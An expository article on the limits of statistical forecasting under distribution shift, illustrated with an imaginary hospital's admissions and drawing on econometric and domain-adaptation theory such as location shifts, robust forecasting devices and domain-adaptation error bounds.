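# Limits of Statistical Forecasting under Distribution Shift

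## What a statistical forecast assumes about the future

Statistical forecasting estimates future outcomes from patterns in past data. Weather services, central banks, retailers and hospitals rely on it, using methods that range from simple averages to large neural networks. All of these methods assume that some patterns in past data will continue, so each can fail when the process behind the data changes. Statisticians call such a change a *distribution shift*, in which the probabilities behind the training data (the data used to build the forecast) differ from those that hold when someone uses the forecast. Meteorologists, economists, epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers have all had to ask how useful a forecast remains after a shift, and how to find that out in advance.

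A hospital that forecasts its daily admissions can illustrate most of the ideas. (The hospital and its figures are imaginary.) Every afternoon an analyst estimates how many patients the wards will admit tomorrow, using ten years of daily counts, the calendar, the temperature and local flu cases. This is one of the easier forecasting problems. The textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* uses emergency admissions over the next two days as an example of something that can be forecast accurately, because demand follows the hour of the day and the time of year, and hospitals keep long records.

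### A forecast as a conditional distribution

Let $Y$ be tomorrow's admissions and $X$ the information available to the analyst today. A forecast is an estimate of $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each possible count given those inputs. The analyst collects past pairs of inputs and outcomes and picks the model whose forecasts have the lowest average error on them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) sets out when this method recovers the right conditional distribution. The error measure must be suitable, and the pairs must be independent draws from a single source.

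That source is the *data-generating process*, the real mechanism that produces the observations. For the hospital it includes infections, falls on icy pavements, doctors' referral habits and the rules for who gets a bed. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) formalize it simply in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. On day $t$ the process has a true distribution $G_t$, the forecaster issues a distribution $F_t$, and the outcome is one random draw from $G_t$. An ideal forecaster has $F_t = G_t$ every day.

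Nobody observes $G_t$. The hospital records 143 patients, and it cannot rerun the day to see what other counts were possible. Any check of the forecasts must therefore pool many days, which makes sense only if the days have something in common.

### What "the same process" means

The strictest version of this assumption is that the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). This means that every observation comes from the same distribution, and that someone who knew the distribution would learn nothing about one observation from the others. Rolls of one die meet this assumption, but hospital admissions on successive days mostly don't, since a flu wave can fill the wards for weeks.

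*Exchangeability* is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. A sequence is exchangeable if shuffling its order leaves its joint probability unchanged. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, illustrate it with draws from an urn of two colors in unknown proportion. The order of the draws is uninformative, but each draw improves the estimate of the proportion. Bruno de Finetti showed that an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one generated by picking a distribution at random once and then drawing from it independently. The distribution in that construction cannot change partway through the sequence. Fortini and Petrone also stress that exchangeability describes the forecaster's information and not the physical mechanism. An analyst who treats all January Mondays as interchangeable is judging, perhaps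 wrongly, that their dates don't matter.

*Stationarity* allows the order of observations to matter, but still not their date. The Duke University notes *Stationarity and differencing* define a stationary series as one whose mean, variance and autocorrelation (its correlation with its own earlier values) are constant over time. A busy Tuesday can make a busy Wednesday more likely, as long as the effect is the same size in 2016 and 2026. Raw admissions are not stationary because of weekly cycles, yearly cycles and population growth. Analysts remove these patterns, or model the day-to-day changes instead of the levels, and hope that what remains is stationary.

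Common methods lean on these assumptions in different places.

| Method | What it does at the hospital | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | Forecasts the average day on record | The mean, and the spread if it comes with an interval |
| Regression and most machine-learning predictors | Fits admissions to weekday, temperature and flu cases | The relation from inputs to admissions; the standard guarantees also treat the pairs as i.i.d. |
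| Autoregression | Fits tomorrow's count to the last few days' counts | Stationarity, once trend and season are out |
| Standard Bayesian models | Start from a prior distribution and update it with each day's count | Exchangeability, often only within groups such as Mondays |
| Conformal prediction | Sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors | Exchangeability of past and future errors |

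Statistical forecasts can allow for a changing world. They usually assume that the way in which the environment is changing will continue, according to the textbook section *What can be forecast?*. For example, *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, a study of hospitals in England, found that assuming no change in current admissions was rarely better than including at least a trend. A trend is a pattern of change that a model can project forward for as long as the pattern lasts.

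### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes while the other stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines them this way.

In a *covariate shift*, the frequency of the inputs changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose the hospital used to have two days a year above 32°C and now has twenty. If a given temperature still leads to the same rate of admissions, a model that has the right relation between the two doesn't need to change. But the analyst had only a handful of days for estimating the relation at 32°C, and none at 38°C. A 38°C day is *out-of-distribution*, meaning absent from the training data or very rare in it, and the forecast for it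 is an extrapolation.

A *change in the base rate*, also called label shift or prior probability shift, alters $P(Y)$ and leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ alone. Suppose 20% of the patients who arrive at an emergency department need a bed, and 60% of those patients are breathless, compared with 15% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a breathless patient then has a 50% chance of needing a bed. In a bad winter, the base rate rises to 35%, while the symptoms within each group stay the same. A breathless patient's chance of needing a bed is now 68%, and a hospital that still plans with 50% will underestimate how many beds it needs. The relation from inputs to outcomes has changed here too, but only because the base rate has, so anyone who learns the new base rate can correct every forecast with Bayes' rule.

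Under *conditional shift*, or concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, and no such shortcut is available. For example, after a walk-in clinic opens across the road, a cold Monday in flu season brings 120 admissions instead of 140. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that track what students know, calls this perhaps the most difficult of the three to adapt to, because $P(Y \mid X)$ is what a model trained on labeled examples tries to estimate. If the inputs look the same as before, the analyst learns of the change only from the forecast errors.

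The last kind comes from econometrics and describes the outcome series. A *location shift* is a lasting change in the average level of a variable. For example, a neighboring emergency department closes permanently, and mean admissions rise from 120 to 150. A location shift can overlap with the other kinds. If the closure is not among the model's inputs, this is also a conditional shift. If admissions had risen instead because flu cases jumped to a new level, it would also be a covariate shift.

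Econometric theory distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability: chance within a known distribution, outliers at unknown times, and unannounced shifts of the distribution itself. Economists single out the third because it alone keeps forecasts wrong on average. *Seeing into the Future* (Castle and Hendry, 2019) points out that almost all regression models for time series have a constant average built in, and that their forecasts keep returning to it. For example, an autoregression might forecast tomorrow's patients as 120 plus half of today's excess over 120. If a typical day after the closure brings 150 patients, the model forecasts 135 for the next day, and the hospital is 15 beds short on average until somebody refits the model. Had the closure been public knowledge, the analyst could have adjusted the forecast in advance.

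### Shifts from outside and shifts the forecast causes

In all these examples, something other than the forecast caused the change. The same is true of COVID-19, which would have reached hospitals whatever analysts had published. *Why does forecasting fail?* uses its arrival to show how emergency departments' historical data can suddenly become less informative about the future.

A forecast can also cause a shift by changing what people do. In an example from the same chapter, a forecast that intensive-care demand will outstrip supply leads a government to impose a lockdown, which slows the epidemic and leaves the beds empty. A currency forecast can instead help bring about the rise it predicts, because people who expect the currency to rise buy it today and push the price up. Similarly, a forecast of 180 admissions might prompt a hospital's managers to postpone planned operations and divert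 ambulances, so that only 150 patients come. The forecast is then off by 30, but 180 may have been an excellent estimate of admissions without those measures. Machine-learning researchers study such cases under the name *performative prediction*.

The two sources of change limit forecasting in different ways. When the change comes from outside, the outcome does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the forecaster is limited by a lack of information. When the forecast causes the change, the outcome depends on the announcement and on how people respond to it, so more records from a period without the forecast may not help. Low error is also not good evidence of foresight in this case. A hospital that forecasts 130 admissions and then admits patients until it has 130 will have a very accurate record. The hospital is *steering*, which means lowering prediction error by changing what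 happens rather than by learning what would happen.

### Stating a forecast and scoring it

A *point forecast* is a single number, such as 132 admissions tomorrow. An *interval forecast* gives a range and a probability, such as 100 to 140 with 90% confidence. A *probability forecast* gives the probability of an event, such as a 70% chance that more than 130 patients need a bed, or, in its fullest form, the probability of every possible count.

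*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An event should happen on about 30% of the days when the analyst gives it a 30% chance. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. Over a year, daily 90% intervals should contain the outcome on about 329 days.

If a hospital's daily admissions follow a bell curve around 120 with a standard deviation of 12, the interval from 100 to 140 contains about 90% of days. If the mean rises to 150, the same interval contains only about one day in five. Castle and Hendry trace such failures to the formulas behind the intervals, most of which assume that the model is the data-generating process. The stated 90% therefore applies to the hospital only while the model accurately describes its admissions.

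The usual score for comparing forecasts of a yes-or-no event is the *Brier score*, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an average score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, while forecasting either 90% or 50% gives an average of 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper score*, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

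For a quantity such as the number of admissions, the standard proper score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $x$, and $y$ is what happened, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 when the outcome is at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise. The formula computes the Brier score of the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below each threshold, then adds up these scores over all thresholds. The result is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it is the absolute error. If 142 patients arrive, a point forecast of 130 scores 12. A forecast that put half its probability on 120 and half on 140 gets a better, lower score of 7 because it included some uncertainty.

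However, Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the score has to suit the forecast's use.

### Calibrated but uninformative

An analyst could get good calibration with almost no work by finding that admissions exceeded 130 on 20% of days in the ten-year record and announcing a 20% chance every afternoon. This forecast is calibrated as long as the long-run frequencies hold, but it does not help decide whether to call in extra nurses tomorrow.

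Gneiting and colleagues applied this in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, they drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to represent everything a forecaster could find out about the current state. They then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster issued exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored $\mu$ and always issued the overall distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2. A common check of calibration is to plot a histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, which should be flat. The histogram was essentially flat for both forecasters, and for two others whose forecasts contained deliberate errors.

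The ideal and climatological forecasters differ in *sharpness*, the concentration of the forecast distribution. Given their variances, the ideal forecaster's 90% interval is 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is 4.7, and their expected CRPS values are 0.56 and 0.80, respectively. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. This is still the working standard in meteorology, where *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) uses it to compare the two kinds of model.

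*Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes differences in sharpness between calibrated forecasts purely to the information that each one uses. The hospital's sharper forecast uses information such as flu cases and temperature, along with their relations to admissions, and each added relation is another that can change. The vague forecast is also vulnerable to shifts, since its calibration depends on a stable long-run distribution.

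### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory gives the firmest answers. It usually sets a limit on the forecast error, assuming the process changes only in a specified way, and it can also prove some tasks impossible. Checking whether a particular hospital's admissions meet that assumption requires data. In controlled experiments, researchers withhold part of the data, such as every day above 32°C, or alter a simulated process. Because they know exactly what changed, they can trace a failure to its cause, but the experiment can't show how often such changes happen outside it.

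Retrospective tests, or *backtests*, run a method on past periods as if they were still to come. The shifts in these periods are real, but the people who design the test already know what happened, and information from after the forecast date can enter the model or the test design, which is called *leakage*. Real-time forecasts largely avoid this problem because the forecaster commits to them before the outcome occurs. However, they accumulate slowly, and a hundred forecasts of one epidemic are closer to one test of a shift than to a hundred separate tests.

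Case reports of deployed tools show that a tool failed in an institution that was relying on it. They cannot establish a failure rate, because a hospital whose model kept working has little reason to write it up. Where predictions alter outcomes, even a long record of accuracy is ambiguous. The most useful evidence in that case is a field study that compares places where people acted on the prediction with similar places where they did not, preferably assigned at random. Such studies are slow and expensive, and a result from one hospital may depend on how its staff responded.

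## Theory: unannounced shifts in the process being forecast

Economists developed much of the theory of unannounced shifts while trying to explain why large econometric models have often forecast worse than rules such as "same as last period", even though the models contain information about causes that should make them more accurate. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, attributes most of this failure to structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how the economy behaves, and little of it to missing information about the economy's normal workings.

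### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, define three kinds. Let $\epsilon_t$ be a random variable and $I_{t-1}$ the information available one period earlier. The variable is *intrinsically unpredictable* if that information makes no difference to its distribution:

$$D(\epsilon_t \mid I_{t-1}) = D(\epsilon_t)$$

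The best forecast for a roll of a fair die gives each face a probability of one sixth, and no amount of data improves on it. Most quantities that people forecast have a predictable part as well as an intrinsically unpredictable remainder, such as the scatter left in hospital admissions after the analyst has allowed for flu, weekday and temperature.

*Instance unpredictability* means that extreme draws from an unchanged distribution have a non-negligible probability, but nobody can foresee their timing or size. A hospital might know that a major accident sends it dozens of extra patients about once every five years, but not when the next one will happen.

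Under *extrinsic unpredictability*, the distribution shifts at a time nobody foresaw, so that $D_{t+1} \neq D_t$ for some $t$. The probabilities calculated from past data are then wrong, and the forecaster has no warning of it, whereas with the other two kinds a forecaster can in principle calculate the right probabilities in advance. Such shifts are much easier to model afterwards than to forecast, because an analyst can usually describe a shift once it has happened, at worst by adding a variable that switches from 0 to 1 on the date of the change.

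The second and third kinds are closely related. A sudden, permanent fall in a share price is a single outlier in the series of daily price changes but a location shift in the price. Several of the remedies below use this relationship.

### Outlier or shift?

After one extreme outcome, a forecaster can't tell whether the process has produced a rare draw or has changed. A second extreme outcome is much more informative. By Chebyshev's inequality, any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies

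$$\Pr(|y-\mu| \ge s\sigma) \le \frac{1}{s^2}$$

An outcome at least ten standard deviations from the mean therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 100, and two in a row, if independent, have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. But if the mean has moved close to those outcomes, they are now typical.

Suppose a forecaster initially gave odds of 1 in 1,000 that the mean had shifted far enough to make outcomes at least 10 standard deviations from the old mean certain. By Bayes' rule, the first such outcome raises the probability of a shift to at least 9%, and the second raises it to at least about 91%. These are lower bounds because they assume the fattest tails that Chebyshev's inequality allows.

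The calculation is valid only if the draws are independent. Financial returns are not, because they go through volatile spells in which one extreme day makes another more likely, even without a shift in the mean. The calculation also covers only a single series, and someone who watches thousands will see some improbable pairs by chance.

Long-run history fits shifts in the average better than rare draws from an unchanged distribution. Hendry and Mizon point out that the average age at death has risen from about 40 to about 80 since 1400, and it is implausible that today's lifespans are a run of lucky draws from the medieval distribution. They also cite the economist Robert Barro's count of 84 collapses in consumption across 21 countries over about 150 years, mostly due to wars. The collapses add up to almost 300 bad years, or about three and a half years each on average.

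### The best forecast under the wrong distribution

Textbooks prove that the conditional expectation is the forecast with the lowest mean squared error. For any forecast $g$, with all expectations conditional on the available information,

$$E[(y-g)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (E[y]-g)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is zero when $g = E[y]$. The proof is sound, but $E$ has to refer to the distribution that will generate $y$, and a forecaster has only the distribution that held until now.

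Hendry and Mizon (2010), in *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization*, trace the consequences in a simple case. Let each outcome be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The forecaster uses the latest known mean, $\mu_{t-1}$, so the error is

$$e_t = \epsilon_t + (\mu_t - \mu_{t-1})$$

A forecast equal to the old mean has an average error of zero under the old distribution. If the mean then shifts by $\Delta\mu$, the average error becomes $\Delta\mu$ and the mean squared error becomes $\sigma^2 + (\Delta\mu)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the new distribution. For example, if the variance stays at 1 and the mean moves from 2 to 6, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 17.

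Adding a constant $\delta$ to the forecast changes the mean squared error to $\sigma^2 + (\Delta\mu-\delta)^2$, so any $\delta$ between 0 and 8 would have reduced it. But the forecaster had no way to know this, and someone who added 3 before the mean *fell* by 4 would have had a mean squared error of 50. The result means that the conditional expectation is no longer guaranteed to be the best forecast, but it doesn't show which forecast to use instead.

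A Bayesian might object that forecasters should assign probabilities to possible shifts and take the expectation over all of them. That forecast is again the best one, given those probabilities. Hendry and Mizon do not dispute the mathematics, but they doubt that anyone could write down a distribution of breaks once and for all, because innovation keeps producing changes that nobody has listed.

Not knowing about a location shift makes forecasts wrong on average, while ordinary missing information does less harm. If the hospital's analyst leaves out flu cases, the forecasts become less accurate but remain right on average as long as the distribution holds.

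### Forecasts of future forecasts

The same problem affects the *law of iterated expectations*, under which today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should therefore raise it today. Economists use this law in theories of saving and investment to connect plans made at different dates.

Take a series that closes half of the gap to its long-run mean $m$ in each period:

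$$y_t = m + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - m) + \epsilon_t$$

To prove the law, we average $y_{t+1}$ over its conditional density $f(y_{t+1} \mid y_t)$ and then average the result over the density of today's value, $p(y_t)$. The product of $f$ and $p$ is the joint density of the two values, so integrating out $y_t$ leaves the plain average of $y_{t+1}$.

Now suppose $m$ rises from 2 to 6 between the two dates. Under the new rule, the first step gives $3 + 0.5\,y_t$. Today's value still comes from the old distribution, which has a mean of 2, so the second step gives $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, which lies between the old mean of 2 and the new mean of 6. The third step fails because $f$ belongs to the new distribution and $p$ to the old one.

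The law remains true as a theorem, and Hendry and Mizon accept that it holds whenever all the expectations refer to one distribution. The average of 4 is correct for the first period after the shift, because that period starts from a value of the old process. But the law fails as a guide for people who live through the shift. They expect 2, and when they later revise their forecasts, the revision combines ordinary news with the change in the mean. Hendry and Mizon conclude that many derivations of standard macroeconomic models are invalid, because these models assume that people plan with the law. That conclusion is strongest for models in which shifts take everyone by surprise. A model whose households assign probabilities to several regimes in advance can keep the law, as long as the next regime is one of them.

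### Robust forecasting devices

How a shift affects forecasts over time is easiest to see without noise. Suppose the same series is at 2 when $m$ changes to 6. The table compares a forecaster who keeps the old model with two who use simpler or modified rules. Errors are in brackets.

| Period after the shift | Outcome | Old model | "Same as last period" | Differenced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
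| 1 | 4 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| 2 | 5 | 3 (2) | 4 (1) | 5 (0) |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 (2) | 5 (0.5) | 5.5 (0) |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 (2) | 5.5 (0.25) | 5.75 (0) |

The old model misses by 2 in every period, even though it receives each new outcome, because it predicts the series will fall halfway back to 2. The hospital that was 15 beds short every day had the same problem. The error grows to 3 for forecasts two periods ahead, 3.5 for three, and almost 4 in the long run.

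The forecast "same as last period" doesn't use a mean that could go out of date, so its errors shrink as the series settles. The differenced model applies the old slope to changes instead of levels. It forecasts the last value plus half of the last change, and misses only in the first period after the shift. Econometricians call such rules *robust*, although they don't predict the shift and initially miss by as much as the old model.

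Robust rules forecast less accurately than the correct model when there is no shift. If the noise has variance 1, the correct model has an error variance of 1, compared with $2/(1+0.5) = 1.33$ for "same as last period" and 2 for the differenced model. The differenced model's error variance is 2 because yesterday's noise enters the forecast and today's noise enters the outcome.

Whether this extra error is worth accepting depends on how often shifts occur and how quickly someone repairs the old model. In the example, each shift adds 4 to the old model's expected squared error in every period until the repair. The robust rule, "same as last period", adds about 5.3 in total for each shift, plus 0.33 in every period. If a repair takes ten periods, the robust rule does better overall as long as shifts are fewer than 104 periods apart on average.

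Hendry tried such rules on British data. After a 1984 law allowed interest on checking accounts, people held more money in them. A model of money demand that ignored the new interest payments made 20 quarterly forecasts, and almost none of their intervals contained the outcome. A differenced version of the model had no systematic error, but its intervals were wider.

A model that included the new interest payments did better still. Its errors had a standard deviation of 1.19%, compared with 2.25% for a rule that repeated the last quarter's growth. However, it used same-quarter values of other variables, which a real forecaster would have had to predict, and the change in interest payments was also hard to forecast. Hendry makes a similar point about the oil crisis of the 1970s. A model of inflation that included oil prices would have failed unless somebody had forecast the oil price.

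Hendry and Mizon report a similar gain for Japanese exports, which collapsed in 2008. Over the next three years, a robust version of an autoregression had a root mean squared error of 0.098, against 0.124 for the original. The robust version did overshoot at turning points. Both tests are retrospective, and the researchers picked periods they knew contained a large shift.

### Why shifts in the mean dominate

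A forecast can go wrong in many other ways. In 1998, Michael Clements and David Hendry published a taxonomy that splits the forecast error into a sum of terms, one for each source of error. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, extend this taxonomy to shifts that happened some time before the forecast. They write the series as deviations from its mean $\mu$, $y_t - \mu = \rho\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \epsilon_t$, and ask which of the error terms in the taxonomy are zero on average.

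| Source of error | Average effect on the forecast error |
|---|---|
| The slope $\rho$ changes, but the mean does not | Zero |
| The mean $\mu$ changes | Not zero |
| The model has the wrong slope for the old process | Zero |
| The model has the wrong mean for the old process, for instance after an earlier shift that it ignored | Not zero |
| The series is still far from its new mean when the forecast starts, and the model has the wrong slope | Not zero |
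| Sampling error in the estimated slope or mean | Zero or very small |
| Future noise | Zero |

A change in the slope does not affect the average forecast error, because the slope multiplies the deviation from the mean, which is positive about as often as it is negative. Suppose the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the mean stays at 2. The old model then forecasts 0.3 too low when the series is at 3 and 0.3 too high when it is at 1. With unit noise, these errors still raise the mean squared error by about 0.25, compared with 4 for the location shift from 2 to 6.

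In practice, the two kinds of change often occur together. An autoregression with intercept $\gamma$ and slope $\rho$ has mean $\gamma/(1-\rho)$. If the intercept stays at 1, a rise in the slope from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the mean from 2 to 5. Castle and colleagues call this an *induced* shift and show that mistaking it for a change in the intercept can make forecasts worse.

In one example, a simple autoregression was fitted to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid lockdowns, and used to forecast January 2021 to June 2022. It fitted the past very badly but forecast well. Adding seven variables to mark the sudden changes of 2020 gave a much better fit but very poor forecasts.

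The taxonomy suggests an explanation. Leaving shifts out of an autoregression pushes its estimated slope toward 1, and with a slope of 1 its forecast is close to the last observed value. The badly fitting model had therefore become a robust forecasting device unintentionally. The better-fitting model included the lockdowns as changes in level but did not allow for possible changes in slope. Castle and colleagues propose letting the slope change at the same dates as the level.

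### How much of the past to use

Once a shift has happened, the forecaster can drop the older data. This removes the bias but leaves fewer observations, so the estimates become noisier. For small shifts, the added noise increases forecast error more than the bias would have.

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, calculate how large a break must be before dropping the older data improves the forecast. They compare a forecast from the full sample with one from only the data after the break, and measure the break in standard errors of its estimated size. If the forecaster knows the date of the break, dropping the old data helps once the break exceeds one standard error. Usually the forecaster must also estimate the date, which raises the threshold to 2.99 standard errors for a break 15% of the way through the sample and 1.18 for one at 85%.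 After an early break, the estimated date tends to be too late, so the forecaster throws away useful data.

Suppose the hospital has 120 days of independent counts with a standard deviation of 12. The standard error of the estimated shift is about 3.1 patients whether the break comes after day 18 or day 102. By Boot and Pick's thresholds, the analyst should model the early break only if the shift exceeds about 9 patients, and the late break only if it exceeds about 4. A rise of 30 patients is well above both thresholds.

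The analyst can also combine the full-sample and post-break forecasts. If the break date is known and the break measures $z$ standard errors, the best weight on the full-sample forecast is $1/(1+z^2)$. For a break of two standard errors, that weight is one fifth. In Boot and Pick's simulations, such combinations beat the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates.

They then applied their test to ten-year windows of 130 monthly US series. With a simple autoregression, a standard test found a break in 21.9% of the windows, while their test found one large enough to matter for forecasting in only 10.2%. With six lags, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. Around the 2008 financial crisis, however, their test found at least as many breaks as the standard one.

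The choice of window also depends on the model, because a flexible model needs more data. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a bound on a model's error beyond the unavoidable noise. Leaving out constants, it has three parts for a model trained on the last $k$ periods:

$$\text{excess error} \lesssim \text{misspecification} + \text{estimation error} + \max_{t-k \le \tau \le t-1} \mathrm{TV}(P_\tau, P_t)$$

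Misspecification is the error of the best model in the chosen class. The last term is the largest total variation (TV) distance between the distribution at the forecast date and the distribution in any past period of the window. The TV distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A longer window reduces the estimation error but can only increase the last term or leave it unchanged.

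In the worked example, the true relation is a line plus a small wave of height $\gamma$, and the slope of the line drifts by $\eta$ per period. A straight-line model fitted to a window of $k$ periods has an error bound of about $\gamma^2 + 1/k + k\eta$. A flexible model can fit the wave but learns more slowly, so its bound is about $k^{-2/3} + k\eta$. Faster drift favors the straight-line model. With a drift of 0.0001 and all constants set to 1, the best window is about 100 periods for the straight-line model and about 200 for the flexible one. At these windows, the bounds are 0.03 for the straight-line model and 0.05 for the flexible model if the wave has height 0.1, and 0.11 and 0.05 if it has height 0.3.

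Capponi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the returns of 17 US industries. In each of three recessions between 1990 and 2009, a linear model trained on the last 64 months did better in more than half of the industries than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all past data.

Some of the loss is provably unavoidable. If the past distributions may differ from the current one by up to $V$, no method can guarantee an error below the order of $V$. This matters most for unannounced shifts, because when a break falls between the last observation and the forecast date, every past period is far from $P_t$ and the last term is large for every window.

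### Many breaks do little harm

If shifts are common and are the main cause of forecast failure, models that adapt should usually forecast better than models that don't. Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested this on 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993. They paired each series with every other, giving 5,700 relations that each use the past of two series to predict one of them. A test that should reject stability for 10% of stable relations rejected it for more than 70% of the 5,700.

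Stock and Watson then compared one-month-ahead forecasts from sixteen models. In 57% of the pairs, the most accurate model had coefficients that were either fixed or re-estimated on all the data so far. Two-series models with drifting coefficients were the most accurate in only 10% of the pairs, usually by a small margin. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* quotes their conclusion, from the published version, that statistically significant changes in parameters "might be only marginally significant from a forecasting perspective".

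This conflicts with the theory less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, Stock and Watson had converted most of the series to changes or growth rates, which turns a location shift in the level into a single outlier, so their fixed models already had some of the protection of a robust rule. Second, tests for shifts in the intercept rarely found any. Most of the instability was probably in the slopes, where, according to the taxonomy, it adds variance but no systematic error.

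The findings count against inferring that forecasts must often fail because breaks are common. Rossi (2021) cites Stock and Watson's work as evidence of instability in a wide variety of economic and financial series. But a break matters to a forecaster only if it is large and moves the mean of whatever the model predicts. Counting wins can hide rare, large failures. In a small fraction of the pairs, the fixed-coefficient models forecast quite poorly while the models that kept updating did well.

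## Theory: when a model can be carried to new conditions

Robust rules such as "same as last period" adjust to a shift only after their first errors, so they can't help a forecaster who needs a good forecast before any outcome from the new conditions has arrived. Machine-learning researchers call this problem *domain adaptation*. A model is trained on data from a *source* domain, such as the past or a hospital with good records, and has to work in a *target* domain with few known outcomes or none.

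### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose every past observation had an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y$ always equaled the input. In one possible world, $y = x$ everywhere, so $y = 2$ at $x = 2$. In another, $y = x$ up to $x = 1$ and $y = 2 - x$ after that, so $y = 0$ at $x = 2$. Because these two outcomes are 2 apart, any forecast for $x = 2$ is wrong by at least 1 in one of the worlds. Even a million more observations between 0 and 1 would not help, because they would be the same in both worlds.

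A forecaster can express this doubt with a probability forecast. Putting half the probability on 0 and half on 2 gives a CRPS of 0.5 in either world, while the point forecast of 1 scores 1. But the even split comes from the forecaster's prior beliefs, and Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged because the past data are equally likely in both worlds.

The hospital has this problem on its first 38°C day. Admissions might keep climbing with the temperature, or they might level off because people stay indoors, and ten years of data from cooler days are consistent with both. The analyst can only choose between them by making an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

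### A bound on the error in the target domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that much of the later theory builds on. It covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the hospital will run out of beds tomorrow. Let $H$ be the set of rules that the forecaster is willing to consider. Every rule $h$ in it satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

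Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of source and target cases that the rule $h$ gets wrong. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares the input distributions $D_S$ and $D_T$ by how often pairs of rules in $H$ disagree under each. Half of it is the largest difference between the source and target disagreement rates for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in $H$ achieves.

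Suppose the hospital considers only rules of the form "the beds will run out if it is hotter than $t$ degrees". Any two such rules disagree on days with temperatures between their thresholds, such as 28°C and 32°C, so half the divergence is the largest change in the frequency of any temperature band.

| Term | Value in the example | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the rule | 5% | Past inputs and outcomes |
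| Half the divergence | 10%, because days above 30°C rise from 2% to 12% of the year | Inputs from both periods |
| Joint error of the best shared rule | 7%, from errors on 3% of old days and 4% of new ones | Outcomes from both periods |
| Upper limit on the target error | 22% | |

The proof takes three steps. In the target domain, the hospital's rule can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target domain is at most their rate in the source domain plus half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these steps gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the shared rule's errors in the two domains.

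The hospital can estimate the divergence without new outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since the divergence is large when the classifier does well. The theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error. For a single temperature threshold and 3,650 independent days from each period, this allowance is about 31 percentage points at 95% confidence, more than the other three terms together. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what transfer depends on than for predicting an error rate.

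More input data does not help to estimate $\lambda$. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that quantifying such a term usually requires at least some target outcomes. Suppose hot days affect people differently after the shift, so that the best shared rule is wrong on 40% of new days instead of 4%. The upper limit on the error rate rises from 22% to 58%, which is above the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but the analyst would have the same past records and new temperatures in both cases.

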